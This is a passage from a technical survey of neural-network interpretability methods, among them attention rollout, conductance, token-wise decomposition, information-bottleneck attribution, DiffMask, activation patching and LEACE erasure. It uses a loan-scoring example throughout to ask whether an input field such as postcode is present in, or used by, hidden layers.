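*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) makes the most direct comparison. It measures how far rollout's distribution of influence over token positions lies from the distribution given by gradients. These are the distances for texts of 256 tokens from one collection of web pages, where 0 is a perfect match:

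| Model | Attention only | Fixed weights of one half | Measured weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| falcon-rw-7b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| mpt-7b | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| mpt-30b | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Rollout, which gives the skip a fixed weight of one half, is hardly better in these models than ignoring the skip. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour early tokens in models that read from left to right, as these do. In a six-layer model they trained to predict verb number, rollout's rank correlation with the effect of blanking out tokens was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. But in a sentiment model, its correlation with gradients was only 0.13.

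Rollout can also suggest that hidden layers have lost information when they haven't. For the image model DINOv2-L, a rollout over 24 layers implies that every patch ends up with nearly the same representation. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) points out that this can't be right, because those representations support tasks that need separate answers for different pixels. The fixed skip weight may be part of the problem, but rollout also leaves out normalization, the multilayer perceptrons and the transformations inside attention.

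*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies rollout to the input features of a regression model, which are more like the columns of a bank's records. It stresses that the resulting "flow" describes the rollout calculation, not the exact hidden states.

Networks with Attention Residuals compute an explicit weight for each earlier output, but these weights don't settle the question. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) masked groups of earlier outputs and found that a group's average weight poorly predicted the effect of masking it.

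### Moving a static background out of the hidden layer

In *Embedding interpretable ℓ1-regression into neural networks for uncovering temporal structure*, Kabus, Hackenberg and colleagues (2026) used a skip connection to keep unwanted content out of a hidden layer. Their data were 40 microscope recordings of a mouse's brain, in which active neurons light up against a mostly static background. Their network compresses each video frame into a small map, predicts the next map from the previous five, and decodes the prediction into a full frame.

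They subtract the average frame x̄ before compression and use it again at the output:

$$\hat x_t = (\text{decoder output} + 1)\odot \bar x ,$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. Without this design, the compressed maps showed both the neurons and the background. With it, the background vanished from the maps, and faint activity became easier to see. The average reconstruction error fell from 9.20 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.08 × 10⁻⁵, though the standard deviations were over 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

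Like field d, the average frame strongly affects the output but is missing from the hidden layer. However, the subtraction may explain its absence, and the study doesn't test a skip without the subtraction. The average frame is also the same for every input, so R² doesn't apply to it. If postcode varies between applicants, a skip for it won't necessarily remove it from the hidden layers.

### Decoding weather models partway through

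Beylich and colleagues studied what three weather models have computed at intermediate depths. GraphCast has 16 blocks, ArchesWeather 32 and Aurora 48. After each block, the researchers took the hidden state and passed it to the model's own decoder, which turns the final hidden state into a forecast. Because earlier states may encode the same content differently, they first trained a linear map with a constant term, called a *translator*, to convert each state into the form that the decoder expects:

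$$\tilde X_{\text{final}} \approx W_i\tilde X_i + b_i .$$

For the coarse middle states of Aurora and ArchesWeather, Beylich and colleagues kept the long skip connections in place and combined the translated state with the detail that the skips carry. When they translated the middle state directly to the final state, the decoded forecasts were worse because the high-resolution information on the skips was missing. A forecast decoded with the skips in place depends on both the middle state and the skips, so it can't show that the middle state alone contains a variable.

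The input-to-output skip also means that a decoded temperature map doesn't show that GraphCast's hidden state contains temperature. The skip adds the current weather to the change the network predicts, so the forecast would be a complete and realistic weather map even if the network predicted no change.

Beylich and colleagues avoided this by comparing each forecast's error with that of simply repeating the current weather. With all the blocks removed, GraphCast's encoder and decoder reduced the error to about 30–70% of that level for most variables. Aurora's reduced it to 50–85% and ArchesWeather's to 60–80%. Errors fell further with almost every added block. Geopotential improved early, while humidity improved most towards the end. The 48 test forecasts came from 2020, the same year as the translators' training data, so these results may be slightly optimistic.

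They also compared predicted changes, which removes the current weather from both predictions. For temperature two metres above the ground, the change GraphCast predicted without any blocks had a correlation of 0.94 with the change predicted by the full model. The correlation was only 0.45 in Aurora and 0.46 in ArchesWeather. Beylich and colleagues suggest that GraphCast did better because it also receives information about incoming sunlight. If so, its early state could predict the daily warming without holding much information about the current temperature. Intermediate decoding measures how well a hidden state supports a forecast of a variable, not whether the state still contains that variable's input value.

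Because of Aurora's long skip connections, a high attribution score for humidity doesn't establish that humidity influences the forecast through the coarse middle blocks. An engineer would have to block the skip connections or patch the middle state to find out.

### Tying a field's entry to a single weight

Some designs control which fields can enter the hidden layers at all. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, combined a neural network g with a linear skip from input to output:

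$$F(x) = \sum_j \theta_j x_j + g(x).$$

Training minimises the loss plus a penalty λΣ|θⱼ|, which pushes some of the skip weights to exactly zero. It must also satisfy

$$|W_{jk}| \le M\,|\theta_j| \quad\text{for every unit } k \text{ in the first hidden layer},$$

where W_jk is the weight from field j to unit k. If the skip weight for postcode is zero, every weight from postcode into the hidden layer must be zero too. The constant M sets how much the hidden layer may use a field for a given skip weight. With M = 0, only the linear model remains. As M grows without limit, the constraint disappears and the result is an ordinary unregularised network.

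In LassoNet, a skip weight of zero proves that the field doesn't enter the hidden layer directly, but a nonzero weight only allows it to enter. A field with a skip weight of 2 could still be absent from the hidden layer. An attribution score can't replace the skip weight, because a field with a skip weight of 1 and an effect of −1 through the hidden layer has a score of zero, although it is present in both the skip connection and the hidden layer.

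Lemhadri and colleagues tested the selection on Boston house prices, with 13 real fields and 13 columns of random noise. The version with the lowest test error kept 13 fields, 12 of them real. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) notes that the original method selects fields only by how well they predict. The method could therefore drop salary if income predicts equally well, and a probe could still recover salary from the hidden layer through income.

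The hidden layer of a LassoNet also doesn't contain everything the network uses. *Sparse and geometry-aware generalisation of the mutual information for joint discriminative clustering* (2023), which adapts LassoNet to clustering, notes that the hidden representation lacks the information from the skip connection.

Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, put the control at the input instead. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards. Each input variable sᵢ passes through a learned gate before it reaches any network:

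$$\tilde s_i = \sigma(\phi_i)\,s_i, \qquad \sigma(\phi) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\phi}} .$$

No skip connection bypasses the gates, so every path from a field to the output passes through that field's gate. On 12 simulated control tasks, the researchers added 40 irrelevant variables, half of them random noise and half determined by the program's own actions. The gates recovered much of the performance lost to the extra variables. In one of the easier tasks, all but two gates ended up close to 0 or 1. In a harder swimming task, the gates stayed in between, though the relevant variables still tended to rank higher.

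A gate near zero suppresses a field but never removes it, because σ is always above 0. If the gate is 0.01, a weight of 100 in the next layer restores the field in full. Without such a weight, a probe with the same noise as in the earlier example would get an R² of about 0.01, while a noiseless probe would still get 1. An engineer who wants the field gone can set the gate to exactly zero and check whether the network still performs well.

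## Attribution methods that follow a field through the hidden layers

An ordinary attribution score measures a field's effect on the output across all paths through the network. Some methods divide this score among the hidden units that carry the effect. Others split the hidden activations by the input they came from, or add noise to find which activations the prediction needs. These methods could save an auditor much of the work of patching every field at every layer, provided it is clear whether each method measures if a field is present in a layer, if the output depends on it there, or both.

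### Conductance and the part that bypasses a layer

*How Important Is a Neuron?* introduced *conductance*, which divides integrated gradients among the units of a hidden layer. For field i and hidden unit hⱼ, it is

$$\text{Cond}_i^{\,j} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

with both derivatives taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′) on the line from the baseline to the applicant. The first derivative is the read strength from earlier, and the second is the write strength. The integral is the influence pattern that runs from the field through this unit to the output, covering every path between those points.

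If the layer is a cut, the chain rule makes the products of read and write strength add up over the units to the field's gradient, at every point on the line. Multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ and integrating gives

$$\sum_j \text{Cond}_i^{\,j} = \text{IG}_i .$$

The conductances of a field over all the units in the layer therefore add up to its integrated gradient.

Now suppose skip connections carry the values s₁, s₂, … around the layer. The chain rule then has a second sum, for influence that travels through those values, and the same steps give

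$$\text{IG}_i - \sum_j \text{Cond}_i^{\,j} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \sum_m \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_m}\,\frac{\partial s_m}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

An auditor can find how much of a field's score bypassed a layer by subtracting the field's conductance through the layer from its integrated gradient, without tracing the skip connections. In the loan model with the direct link, an applicant with postcode value 0.5 has an integrated gradient of 0.2 for postcode, measured from a baseline of zeros. The conductance through h₂ is 0.05, so the remaining 0.15, three quarters of the score, bypassed the hidden layer.

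The four-field network from earlier has hidden units h₁ = 0.1a, h₂ = 5b, h₃ = c and h₄ = c, and its output is 20h₁ + h₃ − h₄ + 2d. With every field at 1 and a baseline of zeros, the results are:

| Field | Integrated gradient | Conductance by unit | Total conductance | Shortfall | R² from the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 through h₁ | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9996 |
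| c | 0 | 1 through h₃, −1 through h₄ | 0 | 0 | 0.995 |
| d | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Conductance separates a from d, which have the same score under every ordinary rule. But its totals for b and c are both zero, even though a probe can recover them almost perfectly. An auditor who looked at single units would notice c, because its conductances of 1 and −1 cancel only in the sum. They would still miss b, because conductance is defined to be zero for any unit whose changes don't affect the prediction. Conductance therefore measures how much the network uses a field through a layer. A nonzero value also proves that the layer responds to the field, but not that a probe could recover the field.

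Conductance can also detect the use of a field when ordinary attribution does not. In the earlier variant whose fifth hidden unit cancels the skip connection, the integrated gradient for d is zero, but the conductance is −2 and the shortfall is +2.

The total conductance is similar to the through-layer effect but can differ from it. Suppose the hidden unit and the skip connection each hold a copy of x, and the output is their product. For x = 1 and a baseline of 0, the conductance and the shortfall are each one half. Patching the hidden unit from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1 if the skip stays at 1, but patching it from 0 to 1 has no effect if the skip stays at 0. Conductance falls between these results because both copies change together along the line from the baseline to the input. Conductance and patching agree exactly if the baseline differs from the applicant only in postcode and the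 effects of the layer and the skip on the output are additive.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* tested conductance by switching off single convolutional filters and measuring the change in the output. The tests summed conductance over all inputs, so they concern the importance of hidden units, not of particular input fields. For the ten highest-scoring filters on each of 100 images, conductance had an average correlation of 0.79 with the effect of switching a filter off. In a network that classified the sentiment of text, the correlation was 0.88. The filters' activations correlated only weakly with the effect, at 0.07 for images and 0.19 for text.

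Gradient times activation scored even higher than conductance, at 0.92 and 0.99. The paper calls this partly an artefact of the test, because switching off one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient. In a different check on the images, removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the prediction.

### From single units to groups of units

Units rarely act alone, and two methods from 2026 search for groups of them. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) introduced CODEC in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* and applied it to the image classifier ResNet-50. They borrow two terms from neuroscience, a unit's *receptive field* (what it responds to in the input) and its *projective field* (its effect on the output). A unit's contribution combines the two.

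One study used integrated gradients on 50,000 photographs to compute how much each hidden unit contributed to the top class's score. The researchers added up the contributions within each channel, the map that one filter produces. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a small number of components, to find groups of channels that contribute together.

At every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so many channels were active without contributing much to the prediction. In early layers, a channel with large positive contributions at some positions in the image tended to have large negative ones at others. As with field c, the channel's total could be small even if it strongly affected the output in both directions. This link between positive and negative contributions weakened in later layers.

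To test the groups, Melander and colleagues removed the 2% of channels that mattered most in the two groups linked to the class "black widow". The network largely stopped recognising black widows but still classified other images about as well as before. Across all 1,000 classes, groups based on contributions were more reliable than groups based on activations for identifying the channels a class needed.

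CODEC measures what the network uses, and its groups describe the whole input rather than a single field. To follow one field, an engineer would have to count only the part of each contribution that comes from that field, as conductance does.

*ADAG*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), keeps the two halves of a contribution separate. For each selected neuron in a language model, it computes an *attribution profile* with two lists. If m is the neuron's activation, x⁽ⁱ⁾ is input token i and yⱼ is the model's score for a possible next token j, the entries are

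$$x^{(i)}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x^{(i)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m\cdot\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}.$$

The first list shows which tokens the activation depends on, and the second shows how the activation affects the output. Because the first list doesn't involve the output, it can show that a field reaches a neuron that doesn't affect the output. For unit h₂ in the four-field network, the first list would have an entry of 5 for field b, and the second would have an entry of 0 for the output. An attribution profile therefore measures use, and it also measures whether the neuron responds to the field, which is one requirement for presence.

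In practice the pipeline would not produce that profile, because it first discards neurons whose attribution to the output falls below a threshold (by default 0.5% of the total score being explained), including h₂. An auditor looking for unused copies of postcode would have to turn this filter off.

Arora and colleagues sampled 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the passages that activated them most, and computed how much of the input attribution came from the eight preceding tokens. Those tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. When a loan application is given as a prompt, neurons in later layers may therefore carry traces of the postcode many tokens after it appears.

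The pipeline then groups neurons with similar profiles and has a language model describe each group. A second model predicts the profile from the description alone, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. For eight groups involved in questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", machine-written descriptions averaged 0.77 for the input half of the profile and 0.81 for the output half, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for human descriptions. A high score means that the description predicts the attributions, but it doesn't establish that the group's activations encode "Texas" in a form a probe could read.

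### Splitting a hidden state by input token

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, divide the activations themselves. In a language model that reads from left to right, they write the hidden state at layer l and position i as

$$x_{l,i} = \sum_{k=1}^{i} x_{l,i,k} + b_{l,i},$$

where x_{l,i,k} is the part that comes from token k, and b_{l,i} collects everything that belongs to no particular token. They compute the parts alongside the model's normal run:

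1. At the input, each token's vector belongs entirely to that token. Its part at every other position is zero.
2. Where the model normalises a state, they centre each part separately and divide it by the standard deviation of the complete state.
3. Where attention mixes positions, they apply the model's actual attention weights to each token's parts separately.
4. In the multilayer perceptron, they replace each activation function with its tangent line at the actual input. The slope multiplies every part, and the intercept goes into b.
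5. Skip connections add the old parts to the new ones.

The decomposition takes only one forward pass, and its parts and leftover term always add up exactly to the hidden state.

Of the methods here, this one comes closest to measuring presence. Applied to the four-field network with every field at 1, it would give the fields parts of the hidden layer with lengths of 5 for b, 1.41 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for d, the same order as their R² scores. Following these parts to the output can also measure use. Oh and Schuler subtract a token's part from the final scores and record how much the log probability of the next token falls.

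However, a part can be large without being recoverable. For the loan applicant with income 0.6 and age 0.4, the decomposition splits h₁ = 1.6 into 1.2 from income and 0.4 from age. A probe receives only the 1.6, which other combinations of income and age could also produce. The decomposition relies on a record of how the network computed the activation, which a new model built on the hidden layer wouldn't have.

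The slopes, attention weights and standard deviations also come from the complete input, so subtracting a token's part differs from running the network without that token. For example, when a = b = 1, the unit max(0, 2a − b) has a value of 1, which splits into 2 from a and −1 from b. Subtracting a's part leaves −1, but a run with a = 0 gives 0, because the ReLU replaces the negative sum with 0.

Saturation causes trouble here too. In the earlier example of a saturated network, x gets none of the output, and the whole value of 1 goes into the leftover term.

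Oh and Schuler compared their log-probability measure with attention weights and gradient norms in a language model with 125 million parameters. The correlations were weak across about 190 million pairs of tokens from two text collections. One reason is that the gradient of the log probability approaches zero when the model gives the next token a probability close to one, even if a particular earlier token made that probability so high.

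### Information-bottleneck attribution

Another approach is to add noise to the hidden activations and measure how much can be added before the prediction degrades. *Information-bottleneck attribution* does this for one input at a time. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes and extends the method.

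The first step is to run the network and record the activations R of a hidden layer. The method then mixes each activation with random noise ε that has the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as that activation usually has:

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon .$$

Each activation has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes.

Next comes a penalty on the information that gets through. If the method treats the noisy activations as following a bell curve, the penalty for one activation is

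$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \tfrac12\left[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2\,\frac{(R-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right] - \tfrac12 .$$

For an activation one standard deviation above its mean, this is 0 at λ = 0, about 0.6 bits at λ = 0.5, and about 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9. The method adjusts all the λs by gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{prediction loss} + \beta\cdot\text{information let through}.$$

The constant β sets how strongly the method penalizes information passing through the layer. Activations that the prediction needs keep a high λ, while noise replaces the others. For an image, the last step averages the result over the layer's channels and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the input.

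The method measures the network's use of a field, but in units of information. In the four-field network, noise could replace the value in unit h₂ without affecting the output, so field b would get no score. Field c's two units cancel only because they hold the same value, and independent noise in each would not cancel. Unless β is large, the method therefore has to keep both units, so it detects field c, which the gradient sums miss.

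The method's weak point is that its hidden-layer scores are hard to relate to the input. In a convolutional network, a position in a hidden map corresponds roughly to a region of the image. The loan model has no such correspondence, so a high λ for h₁ would not show whether the prediction depended on income or age. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in a recurrent network that classified film reviews. Each hidden state in that network also carries information from earlier words, and the hidden-layer scores did not identify the relevant words.

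Moving the bottleneck to an earlier layer makes its positions match the input more closely. But the bell-curve assumption then fits worse, and the method overestimates how much information passes and therefore adds too much noise. In a photograph that the network recognised as a broom, the broom faded from the map as Zhang and colleagues moved the bottleneck towards the first layer.

Their input-level version avoids this trade-off in three stages:

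1. Find the best bottleneck at a deep layer, where the assumption is reasonable.
2. Search for noise on the input that produces the same distribution of activations at that deep layer. A generator proposes noisy inputs, and a discriminator tries to tell their activations from those in the first stage.
3. Use this noisy input as the starting assumption for a second bottleneck, this time on the input itself, and optimise it for the prediction.

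The result is a separate score for every pixel or word, in any kind of network. But the last stage depends on the output of the whole network, so the scores include influence that bypasses the deep layer and don't distinguish a from d. They may also miss c again, because noise added to c itself reaches h₃ and h₄ equally and cancels, so keeping c doesn't affect the prediction.

### DiffMask and the hindsight problem

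The simplest way to find out which tokens matter is to delete as many as possible without changing the output. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, point out that this can misrepresent how a network reached its answer. They trained a small network to decide whether one digit occurs more often than another in a sequence, such as whether 8 8 3 1 3 9 contains more 8s than 1s.

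A search for the smallest sufficient input keeps a single 8, because the answer is still yes with only that 8. But the network was right on more than 99% of test sequences, so it must have been counting both digits. De Cao and colleagues call this problem *hindsight bias*, because only someone who already knows the answer can tell that one 8 would have been enough.

Their method, DiffMask, allows a token to go only if the network's own hidden states indicate that it is unnecessary. A small classifier at each layer reads the hidden states up to that layer and votes on every token. Token i stays only if the classifiers at all layers up to ℓ vote to keep it:

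$$z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}, \qquad \hat x_i = z_i\,x_i + (1-z_i)\,b .$$

Here vᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is 1 for keep and 0 for drop, and b is a learned vector that replaces dropped tokens. The network runs again on the masked input. Training pushes the classifiers to drop as many tokens as they can while keeping the new output within a set distance of the original. Because the same classifiers have to work for the whole dataset, the method can't optimize each example's mask separately and find one that preserves the output by chance.

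In the digit task, a classifier given only the input layer kept all six digits, because that layer had not yet combined the digits with the question. A classifier also given the hidden layer kept only the 8s and the 1. De Cao and colleagues then applied the method to BERT models. In one question about where a football team practised, the classifiers dropped the name of an irrelevant hotel only once they were given the hidden states of 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers.

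DiffMask measures use together with a narrow kind of presence. If it drops a token, the output doesn't need that token, and the vote shows that the hidden states contain enough information to identify it as unnecessary. The vote doesn't show that the token itself is missing from the hidden states, and Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery of complete prompts from hidden states suggests that it usually isn't. The classifiers are also probes, each with its own hidden layer, so they may compute that a token is irrelevant even if the network never does.

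A variant of DiffMask masks hidden states instead of input tokens to find which states the rest of the network needs. In the digit task, De Cao and colleagues could infer the correct attribution, which gives equal credit to every hidden state that belongs to a queried digit. The average divergence from this attribution was 0.01 for DiffMask, 1.12 for information-bottleneck attribution and 1.32 for integrated gradients, where 0 is a perfect match. The network was tiny, with two-dimensional hidden states, and nobody has comparable known correct attributions for a large network.

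### Which scores find the units that matter

For large language models, researchers instead test attribution to internal units by keeping the top-scoring ones and disabling the rest. This has exposed a confusion about how to apply integrated gradients inside a network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish three versions:

- Conductance moves the input from baseline to actual value and weights each small change in a unit by the gradient at that point.
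- *IG-inputs* moves the input in the same way, but multiplies the unit's total change by its average gradient.
- *IG-activations* moves the unit itself from its baseline value to its actual value, while the rest of the network stays as it is on the actual input.

To compare the methods, let h₁ = x and h₂ = x², with an output of h₁h₂. As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1.

| Version | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
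|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the three methods, only conductance gives scores that add up to the change in the output. Arora and colleagues call it arguably the most principled of them, but note that recent benchmarks had left it out.

All three methods score a unit for the entire difference between two inputs, so if the inputs differ in only one field, the scores apply to that field. One of the tests used such pairs, including "The parents" and "The parent", to find which neurons make Llama 3.1 8B prefer "are" to "is". The researchers kept the top-ranked neurons, set the others to their average activations and measured *faithfulness*, the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remained. With a gradient method called RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.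 RelP holds the network's nonlinear multipliers fixed and needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients used ten passes and required more neurons.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests rankings of larger components, such as attention heads and whole perceptrons, or of the connections between them. It replaces the activations of everything outside the top-ranked set with those from a run on a contrasting input, then plots faithfulness against the size of the set. One summary score is the average distance of this curve from 1, so lower is better. For connections in Llama 3.1, a random ranking scored 0.74, IG-activations 0.16 and IG-inputs 0.10. RelP and a plain gradient estimate both scored 0.08, so IG's averaging over a path brought no overall benefit in this test.

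*Matryoshka attribution* added conductance to the comparison, along with a method that learns its scores. At each training step, this method picks a random budget k and softly keeps the k components with the highest scores. It replaces the others with activations from the contrasting input and adjusts the scores so that the model's output still favours the original answer. With plain gradient descent, the expected result of the first step is a centred and reweighted form of integrated gradients. Later steps can account for interactions between components.

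The comparison uses two scores. The first, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve. The second, compactness, is based on how often the model still prefers the right answer, and gives small sets of components much more weight. These are averages over 12 combinations of model and task in the validation data:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times change in activation | 0.46 | 0.15 |
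| IG-inputs, 5 points | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Conductance, 5 points | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| IG-inputs, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Learned scores | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Using the correct formula made almost no difference, but doubling the number of points on the path made a large difference. How far the learned scores lead depends on the measure. A random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25, and CPR can exceed 1 because removing components that favour the wrong answer strengthens the model's preference. The learned method is also trained on the same difference in preference that CPR measures. On compactness, it barely beats integrated gradients with 10 points. For single neurons in eight grammar and arithmetic tasks, its average CPR was above 6, compared with about 1.5 for integrated gradients, but its compactness was slightly lower, at 0.56 against 0.60.

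All these benchmark scores depend on the output. A ranking could get a perfect score and still rank all the units that carry field b last, because disabling them doesn't change the output.

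## Testing the estimate by changing hidden activations

Conductance estimates how much of a field's influence passes through a hidden layer. An auditor can check the estimate by replacing the layer's activations and running the rest of the network.

### Three runs

As before, h(x) is the layer's activations, s(x) is what skip connections carry around it, G(h(x), s(x)) is the output, and x′ is the same applicant with a different postcode. After an ordinary run on x, the auditor makes three more runs and subtracts the original output from each:

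$$\text{total} = G\big(h(x'),s(x')\big) - G\big(h(x),s(x)\big)$$

$$\text{through-layer} = G\big(h(x'),s(x)\big) - G\big(h(x),s(x)\big)$$

$$\text{direct} = G\big(h(x),s(x')\big) - G\big(h(x),s(x)\big)$$

To measure the total effect, the auditor changes the postcode in the input and lets the hidden layer change with it. To measure the through-layer effect, the auditor gives the network the original input but replaces its hidden-layer activations with those from the changed run. To measure the direct effect, the auditor gives the network the changed input but restores the original hidden-layer activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines total, direct and indirect effects using swaps of this kind, and its indirect effect corresponds to the through-layer effect.

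In the earlier loan example with the direct link, the effect through the hidden layer is 0.04 and the direct effect is 0.12. The total effect is 0.16, so a quarter of it goes through the hidden layer. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) calls this ratio the mediation strength.

The two effects add up because the layer and the link contribute separate terms to the score. Suppose the bank's model also multiplies them, and postcode again rises from 0.5 to 0.9:

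$$\text{score} = h_1 + 0.1\,h_2 + 0.3\cdot\text{postcode} + 0.5\,h_2\cdot\text{postcode}.$$

| Run | h₂ | Value on the link | Postcode's part of the score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.325 | |
| Postcode changed everywhere | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.44 |
| Hidden layer from the changed run | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.465 | 0.14 |
| Original hidden layer restored | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.22 |

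The through-layer and direct effects now add up to 0.36. The remaining 0.08 of the total effect (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4) is the *interaction*, which appears only when both routes change together.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the interaction is zero if the input change leaves either route unaffected, or if the two routes' effects on the output are additive. Otherwise, in a smooth network, its size is at most the product of how far the layer moves, how far the bypass moves, and the maximum curvature of the output in that region. Small changes to the input therefore tend to give small interactions.

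When there is an interaction, the share that goes through the layer depends on which run the auditor starts from. Inserting the changed layer into the original run raises the score by 0.14, or 32% of the total. Restoring the original layer in the changed run lowers it by 0.22, or 50% of the total. Both figures are correct, so an auditor should report both.

The gap can be large in real networks. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several language models both ways. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 Small. On a task with less similar prompts, the correlation in GPT-2 XL was 0.10.

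### What to patch in a residual network

Because the complete residual stream is a cut, patching it recovers the total effect at every depth, whatever the network has learned.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, ran this test on a network that predicts one column of a table from the others. Patching the complete stream recovered about 100% of the prediction at each of the network's 18 layers. Any representation would give this result, though they took it as consistent with a highly distributed one. Patching single attention heads was more informative. In a table of 50 fields, they shifted ten fields and then restored one head at a time. One head recovered 13.2% of the change in the prediction at its best layer, and another moved the prediction 25.5% in the wrong direction.

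A similar problem arises in dividing an effect among the layers of a plain network. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) credits each layer with its own patching effect minus the next layer's, and proves that these credits add up to the total effect when there are no skip connections. But if each patch replaces a whole layer, all the patches have the same effect until the last, so one layer gets all the credit.

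An auditor has to patch the blocks' outputs to separate the blocks' effect from that of the skip connection. In the earlier two-block example, with slopes of 0.5 and −0.4, the auditor raises the input by 1.

| What comes from the changed run | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Complete stream after block 1 | 0.9 |
| Output of block 1 | 0.3 |
| Output of block 2 | −0.6 |
| Outputs of both blocks | −0.1 |

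The skip around both blocks has an effect of 1, and the two blocks together contribute −0.1, for a total of 0.9. The separate effects of the blocks add up to −0.3 because each includes the path through both blocks, worth −0.2, so the sum counts that path twice. An auditor who wants to know what all the blocks contribute should therefore patch them at the same time.

Patching several layers together can also reveal a field that is spread across them. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) tried to change the patients' race in clinical vignettes written by a language model, and found that patching a window of neighbouring layers worked better than patching a single layer. Race in that experiment was a property of the text the model wrote, not an input field.

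### Erasing a field from a layer

Patching replaces one applicant's activations with those from another run. *Erasure* edits every applicant's activations to remove the information a probe can detect about a field, and the auditor then checks whether the outputs change.

The method in *LEACE* (2023) does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For one numerical field, the general formula given in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) simplifies to

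$$h_{\text{new}} = h - c\,\frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\text{Var}(\hat a)} .$$

Here â is the prediction of the best linear probe, ā is the field's average, and c contains each activation's covariance with the field. In the original loan model with independent fields, the formula replaces h₂ with the average postcode value and leaves h₁ unchanged.

After this step, no linear probe can do better than guessing the average, at least on the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that this guarantee doesn't automatically hold for new data and that nonlinear probes may still recover the field. For example, if postcode values are symmetric around their average, a unit holding the squared distance from that average has zero covariance with postcode, so erasure leaves it unchanged even though it shows how unusual the postcode is.

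*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore tests erased activations with a nonlinear probe and with a separate linear probe for each class of the task. The bank's auditor could fit one probe to approved applicants and another to rejected ones.

Erasure and probing can point to different layers. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from BERT and found that the model's predictions depended on it mostly in layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. An older method, INLP, removed hundreds of dimensions without fully erasing the information, which made it hard to tell whether the damage to predictions came from losing parts of speech or from losing other information in those dimensions.

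### Shifting activations in two world models

An auditor can also move a field's value up or down inside a layer. If ŵ is a linear probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, the shift is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\hat w .$$

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used such shifts to study IRIS, a *world model*. A world model is a network that learns to simulate an environment, here the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts later tokens with a 10-layer transformer. The paper's other world model, DIAMOND, generates frames with a U-Net.

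The probes tried to read the positions of objects and the score, which Zhang took from the game's memory. These are properties of the image, not named input fields. The R² scores for Breakout, at the best layer of each network, were:

| Variable | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
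| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

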